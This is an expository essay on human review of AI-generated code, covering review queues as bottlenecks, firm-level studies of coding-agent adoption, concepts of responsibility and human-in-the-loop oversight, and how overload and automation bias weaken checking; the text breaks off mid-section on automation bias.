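# Human review as a bottleneck in AI-assisted work, and how responsibility for failures is assigned

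## What human review does, and the kinds of responsibility

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output and can reject or change it before or after it takes effect. Programmers review AI-written code, doctors review AI-suggested diagnoses, insurance staff review AI recommendations on claims, and military officers review AI-proposed targets. Organisations rely on these checks because AI systems work fast and sometimes make mistakes, which a reviewer may notice.

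Reliance on human review raises three questions. How much does the limit on what people can check in a day slow the whole process, and what gets past them when the work speeds up anyway? When something fails, who gets the blame, and do they deserve it? Why can a long record without accidents mislead people about how safe a process is? The answers depend on what "review" and "responsible" mean, because review covers several different jobs and a person can be responsible for a failure in one sense and blameless in another.

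### A query that passed review

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an ordinary failure at the company, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. In late 2025, one of its engineers wanted to analyse how people were using its AI assistant. The engineer used AI to generate a database query and submitted it in a pull request, a proposed code change that is reviewed before it is added to the program. The query worked in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, and passed the automated tests. It then went through a review, which the engineer describes as thorough, and into the live product.

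The query broke the database under real load. It matched rows from different tables with no limit on the size of the result, which tied up the database's connections and slowed its processors. When alerts went off, the on-call engineers rolled back recent releases, read logs and restarted machines. It took them 28 minutes to find the cause.

The post promotes a diagnostic tool that the company sells, and "thorough" is the engineer's own verdict on the review, so both deserve some caution. The sequence of events the post describes is common. The engineer blames the query. Someone else might ask why the reviewer let it through, why the engineer submitted an AI-generated query, or whether the company had tested it under a realistic load. These questions are about different things, and each may have an uncomfortable answer.

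### Three jobs for one review

Most people think of review as a way to catch errors. At Grafana, review missed the problem with the query, which became an escaped error, meaning one that passes review and takes effect. More care might not have helped much. A reviewer normally reads a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, and a diff doesn't show how a query behaves on a busy database, which was the problem here. An experienced reviewer might have noticed the missing limit, but plenty would not have. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes a failure in which a large language model, the kind of AI system that generates text and code, moved a block of code from one file to another and changed "break", which leaves a loop, to "continue", which goes to the loop's next pass. The change turned a statement that logged errors into an infinite loop, and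 the system crashed. A reviewer who assumes that a moved block is an exact copy will miss a change like that.

Review also helps people maintain their understanding of a system. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team in her entrepreneurship course that shipped features fast until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The underlying problem was that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together, though the students blamed messy code. Storey draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that developers hold a "theory of the system", a mental model that lets them reason about changes, and she calls the gradual loss of this shared understanding cognitive debt. She recommends human code review as one remedy because it spreads understanding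 across a team. Review matters more for this purpose when AI generates the code, because people who write code themselves build a partial model of it, even if they write it badly, while review may be the only time anyone builds a model of AI-generated code.

A review can catch errors and still leave the team without understanding how the code behaves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of how AI changes code review from blog posts and Reddit threads by people who work in software. One of its propositions is that reviewers who shift their attention from individual lines to design and intent lose their grasp of how the code behaves, even if they review carefully. This is a hypothesis for others to test, but the mechanism is plausible. The reverse is plausible too, since Grafana's reviewer could have known exactly what the query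 was for and still missed what it would do to the database.

The remaining job of human review is to make someone answerable for the result. CloudNativePG, an open-source database project, tells its contributors that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) discusses this rule alongside other projects' policies on AI-written code. The person who submits the code must be able to explain it, defend it in review and keep maintaining it. This responsibility is separate from blame, since the rule also applies to changes that work. Respondents to the survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected human review to continue despite automation, and some cited legal risk as the reason.

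A signature can assign responsibility even when the signer has hardly read the work. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, point out that an approval on a pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve it did so, but doesn't record what that person understood. Nominal review is review that an organisation records as done but that has little chance of catching an error. It names a responsible person who may be unable to explain the change when it fails. But knowing they will have to answer for a failure can also make people read more carefully. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues thinks reviews improve when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse.

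*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents, meaning AI systems that write, run and repair code on their own, can already serve every stated goal of review more cheaply, and that compulsory human review of their code gives only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus has a good case on catching errors. An agent can take in the whole file, the tests and the history of every function at once, and it does not tire. What happened at Grafana also does little to support human reading. He grants, however, that an agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. He is less convincing on understanding. He would have agents write explanations at the moment of merging, but Storey warns that generated documentation can make a team appear to understand its code when it does not, which makes the problem harder to detect. He largely concedes that answerability requires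 a human, because he keeps human approval for regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability.

### In, on and over the loop

How much a reviewer can do depends on where the check sits in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its main distinction on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system goes ahead by default and they can step in to stop, change or override it. The paper compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose one system acts only when an operator presses "approve", and another gives the operator a few seconds to press "stop" before it acts. If the operator is away, the first system waits and the second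 goes ahead.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use "over the loop" for a person who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. Baum and Laux would count much of this as a delayed form of being on the loop. The separate name is worth keeping because someone who reads last week's figures can improve next week's decisions but can no longer stop last week's. Delay alone does not put a person over the loop, since a reviewer can still stop decisions that are held for a week before release.

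Most real processes mix these arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. A company that requires a colleague's approval before merging a pull request has that colleague in the loop, while engineers on call, like those who undid the releases at Grafana, are on the loop for the running system. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation of Cursor, an AI coding tool, describes an agent that itself approves pull requests below a risk threshold that a person set once. That person is over the loop for those changes. The platform records the agent's approval, which looks the same as a human reviewer's.

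In principle, being in the loop gives a person the most direct control. In practice, Darapaneni and colleagues list a different failure for each position: the person who must approve everything rubber-stamps, the person who watches and waits loses attention, and the person who sees only totals discovers individual harm late. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, encourages rubber-stamping. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites Baum and Laux for the conclusion that routine approval provides no oversight at all. This is slightly overstated, because even a bored approver may stop a grotesque mistake. But to use the power that a place in the loop gives them, people need time, information and the authority to say no.

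### Four senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the meanings of "responsible" into causal, moral and legal responsibility, and the responsibility that comes with a role. It builds on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. Under the test they suggest, something is a cause of an event if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. At Grafana the set would include the generated query, the decision to merge it and the load on the live database. If any one of these had been missing, the database would have stayed up. So the query and the engineer's submission were both causes, and so was the approval if the merge depended on it. Storms and earthquakes can be causes in the same way, so calling something a cause implies little about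 fault.

Moral responsibility requires more. The person must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee what could follow. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who asks a model for a new feature in an enrolment system. The model writes a division by zero, and the developer approves the change without paying close attention. The program fails when it reaches that expression, and a student cannot enrol. This developer and Grafana's reviewer both let a fault through, but the developer seems more to blame, having skimmed code in which the division by zero was plainly visible. If Grafana's reviewer was as thorough as the engineer reports, the reviewer probably could not have foreseen the outage. If Camargo's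 developer had forty changes to approve that afternoon, the choice to skim would seem less free, and some of the blame would shift to whoever set that workload.

An AI system can cause a failure, and it can have tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person. Philosophers may dispute the claim about choice. Either way, "the AI did it" can correctly identify a cause without establishing who should have done what.

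Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or to paying compensation, and each area of law sets its own conditions for it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant alleging negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Legal liability can differ from moral blame. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything blameworthy itself, and a reviewer who approves work carelessly faces no claim if no one is harmed. Contracts can assign further responsibilities. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, and Farrag and Saber observe that on an ordinary reading the user keeps this duty even when Cursor's own agent does the evaluating.

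Blame and liability concern a harm that has already happened, while role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as checking changes before release or keeping a service running. Camargo's example raises four separate questions: who produced the faulty expression, who should have caught it, who owed the student a working service, and who must now restore it. The engineer who restores it may have had nothing to do with the failure, and preventing the next one may fall to someone equally blameless who controls the tests or the staffing. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, has advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think that worry is overdone, because investigators can trace causes freely as long as they remember that causing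 a harm is only one condition of deserving blame for it.

A role can also be unfair from the start. Porter and colleagues ask that duties be clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes freezing accounts or sending them to collection, with a human reviewer who handles about three hundred proposals a day. They argue that if the reviewer approves a wrongful freeze, the lender's accountability does not transfer to the reviewer. They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its work. A reviewer who took the blame anyway would be in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite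 having had little control over it. When nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

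## When review capacity limits output

A process with several steps can finish work no faster than its slowest step, called the bottleneck. Suppose a team writes ten changes a day and its reviewers can check fifteen. Writing is the bottleneck, and the reviewers have time to spare. If AI lets the team write thirty changes a day, output rises only to fifteen, because review is now the bottleneck. The team writes three times as many changes but finishes only 50% more, and writing even faster would not increase output.

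The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, describes managers who run into this with AI. They give employees the tools and hear that particular jobs are going faster, but the company's overall performance barely changes. In programming, new work is easy to count. GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, reported that coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

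### The arithmetic of a review queue

Delays start well before reviewers run out of capacity. Let λ be the number of items that arrive for review each day and μ the number that a reviewer can check in a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time an item spends in the system, from arrival to the end of its review, is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can check 10 items a day and 8 arrive each day, an item takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a day, on average. The check itself takes a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. If arrivals rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to two days. If 12 arrive each day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by two items a day. After twenty working days, the backlog is forty items, or four days' work.

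Items can wait for review even when the reviewer has capacity to spare, because work arrives unevenly. Items pile up on busy days, and the reviewer can't save unused hours from a quiet day for a busy one. The closer arrivals come to capacity, the fewer quiet hours remain for clearing the backlog.

Little's law, L = λW, relates the mean number of items in the system (L) to the arrival rate (λ) and the mean time each item spends there (W). With 8 arrivals a day and half a day each, about 4 items are open at any time. With 9.5 arrivals a day and two days each, 19 are open. Any two of the quantities give the third, so a team that finishes 20 changes a day and usually has 60 open takes three days per change on average, even if its dashboard shows a different typical review time.

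Little's law needs only stable long-run averages, with as many items leaving as arriving. The formula for W also assumes that a single reviewer works whenever there is something to check. Items must arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times must also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Nobody withdraws an item, and no item comes back for a second review. If items arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day to review, none would wait at rates up to 10 a day. Real teams often have longer delays than the formula predicts, because authors submit in bursts before deadlines and reviewers have other work.

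AI-written work can break two of these assumptions even if new submissions stay at 8 a day. The first is that μ stays fixed. If changes get bigger and each takes 20% longer to check, the reviewer's capacity drops from 10 a day to about 8.3, and the mean time rises from half a day to three days. The second is that reviewed items are not resubmitted. If the reviewer returns one item in ten and the author resubmits it, an item takes a full day on average to pass. If one in five comes back, the 8 new items generate 10 checks a day, which equals the reviewer's original capacity, and the queue has no stable length.

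Backlogs rarely grow forever, because people respond to them. Managers move staff into review, authors hold work back, reviewers spend less time on each item, or changes go through without a reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) follows a software company where several of these happened at once. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

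The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without a comment stayed at about half. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by routing work around human review, and people did not review any faster. The target counted merged pull requests, so it did not measure these changes in review.

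Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 22% longer from first commit to merge or closure than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. Reverts, where a team undoes a merged change, did not become more common. The researchers treat this result cautiously because many defects and incidents do not lead to reverts, and a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert rate.

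### What changed when firms adopted agents

A company with an ambitious target and unlimited AI budgets is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), provides the broadest evidence on ordinary commercial teams. It uses data from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that companies use to monitor their engineering work. The data cover GitHub activity, calendar events, and issues in Jira, where teams list pieces of work and mark them as resolved.

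The economists use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they can compare changes at an adopting firm with changes over the same months at firms that had not adopted. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the firms alike, such as a holiday or an industry slump. But it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of something else that happened at a firm just as it adopted them, such as a new head of engineering who buys coding agents and also demands faster delivery.

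The figures differ across the paper's several versions. A preliminary version, as described by Jellyfish, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 300 million work events at 718 firms. Its abstract separates AI assistants from agents and, for agents, attributes the missing output to a bottleneck in code review. Review times increase, more changes need revision, and reviewers write more comments.

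The version of 14 November draws on 655 firms and 720,542 developers, as the podcast Software Architektur im Stream also reports in *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). The detailed results below are estimated changes after a firm adopts coding agents. They come from an account by the software writer Chris Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
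| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

If 35.7% more pull requests pass through a team's review process and each takes 56.1% longer to gain approval, Little's law implies that the number awaiting approval at any moment slightly more than doubles (1.357 × 1.561 ≈ 2.12). This estimate is rough because the figures are averages over very different firms, but it suggests why developers who look at the queue may feel that the problem is bigger than the increase in either volume or delay.

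The shift in labour probably kept the review queues from growing indefinitely. In the earlier example, a 35.7% rise from 8 arrivals a day would mean almost 11, more than the reviewer could check. Most code reviewers are also programmers, so a firm can move their time from writing to reviewing without hiring anyone. These firms evidently did so, using some of the hours AI saved on writing code to review the code it wrote.

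Woodruff had argued that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim two days later, after reading the November version. He now attributes the gap between the increase in pull requests and the smaller increase in finished issues to reviewers catching bad work and sending it back. The longer reviews, additional comments and flat number of bug reports fit that explanation, but the gap could have other causes. The figures imply about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue, which could mean more failed attempts, or that developers now split tasks into more pieces or submit small improvements that nobody had listed as an issue.

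The result on bugs also covers less than it may seem to, because Jira only contains problems that somebody noticed and wrote down. An outage that affects every customer might count once, the same as a typo on a settings page. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on incidents. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed did mention outages from AI-generated changes, after which the company began to require senior approval for such code.

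Chen and Stratton also built a model of software production and used it to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, because review eventually limits output and better coding tools can't raise that limit. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its starting level.

I would put much more weight on the direction of that comparison than on its size.

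The simulation projects recent relationships five years ahead, but the tools have changed in less than two. Earlier AI assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues, whereas agents had some. The second simulation also assumes that faster review remains effective. Woodruff worries that managers will see the larger number and shorten approval times by approving more readily, which looks the same on a dashboard as effective review done faster.

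### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows individual developers rather than firms and traces the gains through more stages. It combines public GitHub data with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. Because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, the study matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier.

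The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. For developers who had adopted all three, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level, commits (saved bundles of changes) to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, projects worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to 1.3 times. With autocomplete alone, the increases were smaller but also shrank between writing code and releasing it: lines of code rose to 3.28 times the earlier level, commits to 1.36 times, and releases to 1.10 times.

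Their production model treats software as a series of layers, each combining the previous layer's output with new human effort. A tool can make people more productive at a layer, or it can do the layer's work itself and leave a person to review the result. How much of a gain carries through to later layers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without extra eggs. The economists estimate 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

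A worked example shows how strict that is. The model uses a standard form called a constant-elasticity production function. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, it becomes

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-assisted work coming in, H is human effort at the next stage, and Y is what comes out. Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises it by just under 26%, and even an unlimited supply can't push it past 26%. If that output then goes through a second human stage of the same kind, the most that unlimited code can add is 10%, and after a third stage it is less than 5%. Agents do better than this in practice because they also help at the later stages.

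The estimates are consistent with a human bottleneck, but they do not isolate the effect of review. Much of the decline occurs before review, since developers produce 17.3 times as much code but open only 2.5 times as many pull requests. Either pull requests have become several times larger or developers discard much of the generated code. The further decline between pull requests and releases could come from review, testing, coordination or decisions about what to ship. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that releases monthly will still do so if each release contains twice as much.

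Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. If the second explanation is right, the next bottleneck is how quickly users find new apps, and faster review would not remove it. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which Chen and Stratton cover better.

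### The load on reviewers

The company studies count hours and pull requests, but a pull request today may take more work to review than one did two years ago. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the significant lines of code in each change that a person submitted and merged at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for review. The share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending.

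Meta responded by letting some changes merge without a human reviewer if they pass an automated review. The system first excludes sensitive code, then estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident, and finally has a language model read the change. By the time of the paper, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

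That comparison mostly shows that the system can recognise safe changes, since it selects them for low risk. It does not show what would have happened if people had reviewed the same changes. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Its reported 35% reduction in time in review is easier to interpret. Such a system shortens the queue for human reviewers but leaves them the harder changes, so they will probably be able to check fewer properly in a day.

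*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they did a lot of code review, and a survey of 2,590 of the company's developers in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. 60% saw more oversized pull requests than before, and 13% saw fewer. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

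Reviews now take longer for several reasons. Among respondents, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own changes, and 26% said less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common for 40% and less common for 26%. Interviewees described authors passing review comments to an AI agent and returning with another faulty attempt. One experienced developer used to read a trusted colleague's work lightly but now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the colleague has read.

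In these cases, AI moves effort from the author to the reviewer. The author can generate a change with little effort, but somebody else has to work out whether it makes sense. The author may notice only the wait. One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders expect AI's speed but forget to allow time for review. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% of respondents and decreased for 13%.

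Some review problems eased, according to the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said pull request descriptions lacked context less often than before, while 20% said more often. The improvement may be because AI writes descriptions that people used to skip. Interviewees complained that authors ignored comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of these problems. The findings also rely on memories and impressions. About 9% of survey recipients gave usable answers, and people overloaded with reviews might have been especially keen to answer or too busy to.

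Most respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews faster and better, but AI users had slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. The most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI, as some interviewees said they had. Still, respondents had difficulty keeping up even though 82% of them had already used AI for review.

### Why the measurements disagree

Figures from Faros, another company that sells analytics to software teams, look far more alarming than Chen and Stratton's. Faros used data from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-adoption periods, and pull requests merged without any review were up 31.3%. In public GitHub projects, meanwhile, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests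 merged sooner than people's in every month they observed.

| Source | Sample | Comparison | Speed of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Jellyfish data, 655 firms | Firms before and after adopting agents, against other firms | 56.1% longer to approval |
| Faros | 22,000 developers | Each organisation's lowest and highest periods of AI adoption | 441.5% longer in review |
| He and colleagues | One company | AI-labelled and other pull requests by the same author in the same month | About 20% longer from first human review to merge |
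| Agarwal and colleagues | Public GitHub projects | Agents' and people's pull requests | Agents' merge sooner |

Much of the gap between Faros's results and Chen and Stratton's could come from what each compares. In most organisations the period of highest AI adoption is presumably recent, so a before-and-after comparison includes everything else that changed in between, such as layoffs, growth or new security rules. Chen and Stratton subtract the changes that non-adopting firms also went through. Faros also compares the two extremes of adoption, while Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adopting agents at all, including at firms that use them lightly. Using medians can widen the gap further. If a typical review used to take one hour and now takes five and a half, that rise of about 440% may matter less to a project than a smaller percentage rise in reviews that already took days.

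The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges could refer to their number or their share of pull requests. If the number rose by 31.3%, and total pull requests rose by about as much as in Chen and Stratton's firms, the share merged without review would have fallen slightly. If the share rose by 31.3%, it could have gone from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%, which would have very different implications for safety.

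The measured increase in unreviewed changes also depends on whether automated reviews count. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests without a human review nearly tripled, from 11% to 32%. If automated reviews are included, at most 16% of pull requests lacked a review at the end.

Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. This may make Chen and Stratton's results more favourable than those for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't easily explain their disagreement with Faros, which also sells analytics. Differences in tools and dates may explain more. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025) summarises a Jellyfish analysis, which found that pull requests per engineer roughly doubled with full AI adoption while cycle times fell by 24%. The economists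 used data from the same vendor but found a change in the opposite direction. However, Jellyfish's analysis mainly covered interactive tools, as autonomous agents then accounted for less than 0.2% of pull requests, according to a write-up by AI Engineer (2025).

The public projects also differ in that many of their agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and changes that skip review merge quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes skipped review but only 25% of their bug fixes did, so maintainers seem to save their attention for riskier work. The share merged without review also fell over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that agents' pull requests merged faster, but the effect size was negligible. Time to merge excludes pull requests that never merge,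 and a maintainer who uses an agent on a personal project may have read the code without recording a review on the platform.

When people do discuss code in review, AI-generated code seems to need somewhat more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found more comments on AI-generated code but no more rounds.

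Measures of harm are harder to reconcile, because they record different things at different times. A revert happens only when somebody traces a problem to a particular change and undoes it, a bug report only when somebody files one, and an incident only when the fault does visible damage, which can take months. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that made the Cursor agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in short-run reverts. That agrees with He and colleagues and with the flat bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data. Serious incidents could still have become more frequent, so a vendor that counts incidents might find a rise without contradicting any of these three results.

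The company data all show review taking longer once AI agents produce much of the code, but they differ on how much longer and on how often teams let review lapse. Chen and Stratton's design is the best of these for estimating what adoption does to a typical firm in their sample. Because it estimates an average, it can't rule out that some firms cope much worse.

### Why hiring reviewers helps slowly

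Hiring another reviewer clears a backlog only if the new reviewer can take on enough of the work. In the formula, any reviewer can check any item, so if 12 items arrive each day and two reviewers can check 10 each, the backlog shrinks. But suppose 11 of the 12 items involve a payment system that only the first reviewer understands. The second reviewer then has one item a day to check, and the payment system's backlog still grows by one a day.

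Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of code reviews. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, which a company can't simply buy. The figure doesn't show how well people unfamiliar with the code would have reviewed it, and it may partly reflect habit or software that assigns reviewers automatically. Still, faults like the one in Grafana's database query are hard to see without knowing how the system behaves, and developers in Newman and colleagues' interviews said much the same about subtly incorrect AI code. One described a fix for a local problem that would have broken the way nearly everyone views their email.

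A newcomer has to learn the code from the people whose review queues are already full. Suppose the reviewer who can check 10 items a day and receives 8 spends a tenth of the day training a colleague. Capacity falls to 9, and the mean time from an item's arrival to its completed review doubles from half a day to a full day. The training eventually shortens the queue, but for some weeks or months hiring makes it longer. A manager who needs results this quarter may well decide not to hire.

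Review used to be one of the ways developers learned. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that their review exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. When an experienced reviewer explains a design and the author pastes the explanation into an agent, the author learns nothing from it. The survey was inconclusive on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, so the loss of learning may be smaller than the interviews suggest.

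Firms may also be hiring fewer newcomers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub's business service. Their contract review dates were set before GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, came out, and firms with earlier dates tended to adopt it sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Adoption reduced hiring of junior software engineers by 45%, with no detectable change in departures. The study did not examine review, but today's junior engineers are the people who would know the code well in five years. If firms hire far fewer of them, experienced reviewers could become scarcer just as there is more to review.

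AI might shorten the time a reviewer needs to learn a codebase. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents who described how they used AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request, and interviewees relied on it more in unfamiliar parts of the code. If the AI's explanations are accurate, a reviewer could become useful in a new area within days. None of these studies tested whether people who learn a system this way catch as many faults as those who have worked on it for years.

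For now, the quickest way to find capable reviewers is to use the existing team. Its programmers already know the code, and with AI, less is lost when they spend less time writing it. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved in this direction, though some developers dislike the change. One manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues said developers kept asking "When do I do my own work?" when they had too many pull requests to review.

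## How overload weakens review

The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly let review take longer when AI raised the number of changes. An overloaded reviewer can instead spend less time on each item, which keeps the queue short but lets more errors through.

### A model of hurried checking

Suppose that in every minute of reading, a reviewer has the same small chance of noticing an error they haven't noticed yet. The chance of catching it within t minutes is then

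P(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. If k is 0.1, the reviewer has about a 10% chance each minute, and every seven extra minutes of reading halve the chance of missing the error. Now give the reviewer 480 minutes a day, divided equally between items, and let 5% of items contain one error.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Errors arriving | Errors caught | Errors escaping |
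|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 12 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 8 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 120 | 4 | 6 | 1.98 | 4.02 |

Going from 20 items to 60 multiplies the escaped errors by fifteen, because three times as many errors arrive and each is about five times as likely to be missed. Meanwhile, the number of errors caught nearly doubles, so a manager who sees only those could conclude that the reviewer has become more effective. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions usually see only the caught errors, because nobody counts the ones that go unnoticed.

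Three reviewers sharing the 60 items would restore the old chance of catching each error, but would still miss three times as many errors as before. Getting back to 0.09 missed errors a day would take 35 minutes per item, which would require between four and five reviewers. Without more reviewers, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

The numbers are invented, and the model could be wrong in several ways. Some errors are impossible to find by reading, as the fault in Grafana's database query may have been. If a fifth of errors are like that, escapes rise by a factor of six when volume triples, from 0.27 a day to 1.68. Reviewers also need time to understand each item. If that takes five minutes, a reviewer with 96 items a day has no time left to look for errors. A sensible reviewer, however, skims routine items and reads risky ones closely instead of giving each equal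 time, which lets fewer serious errors through than the model implies.

Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. When examiners are promoted, their employer gives them fewer hours per application. The promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. These were experienced people doing a familiar job, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

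The model's weakest assumption is that k stays the same. This implies that a reviewer is as alert on the fiftieth item as on the first, and as suspicious of a machine that is nearly always right as of one that is usually wrong. Experiments on people who check machines show that both alertness and suspicion change with these conditions.

### Following the machine

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about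 65% of the time.

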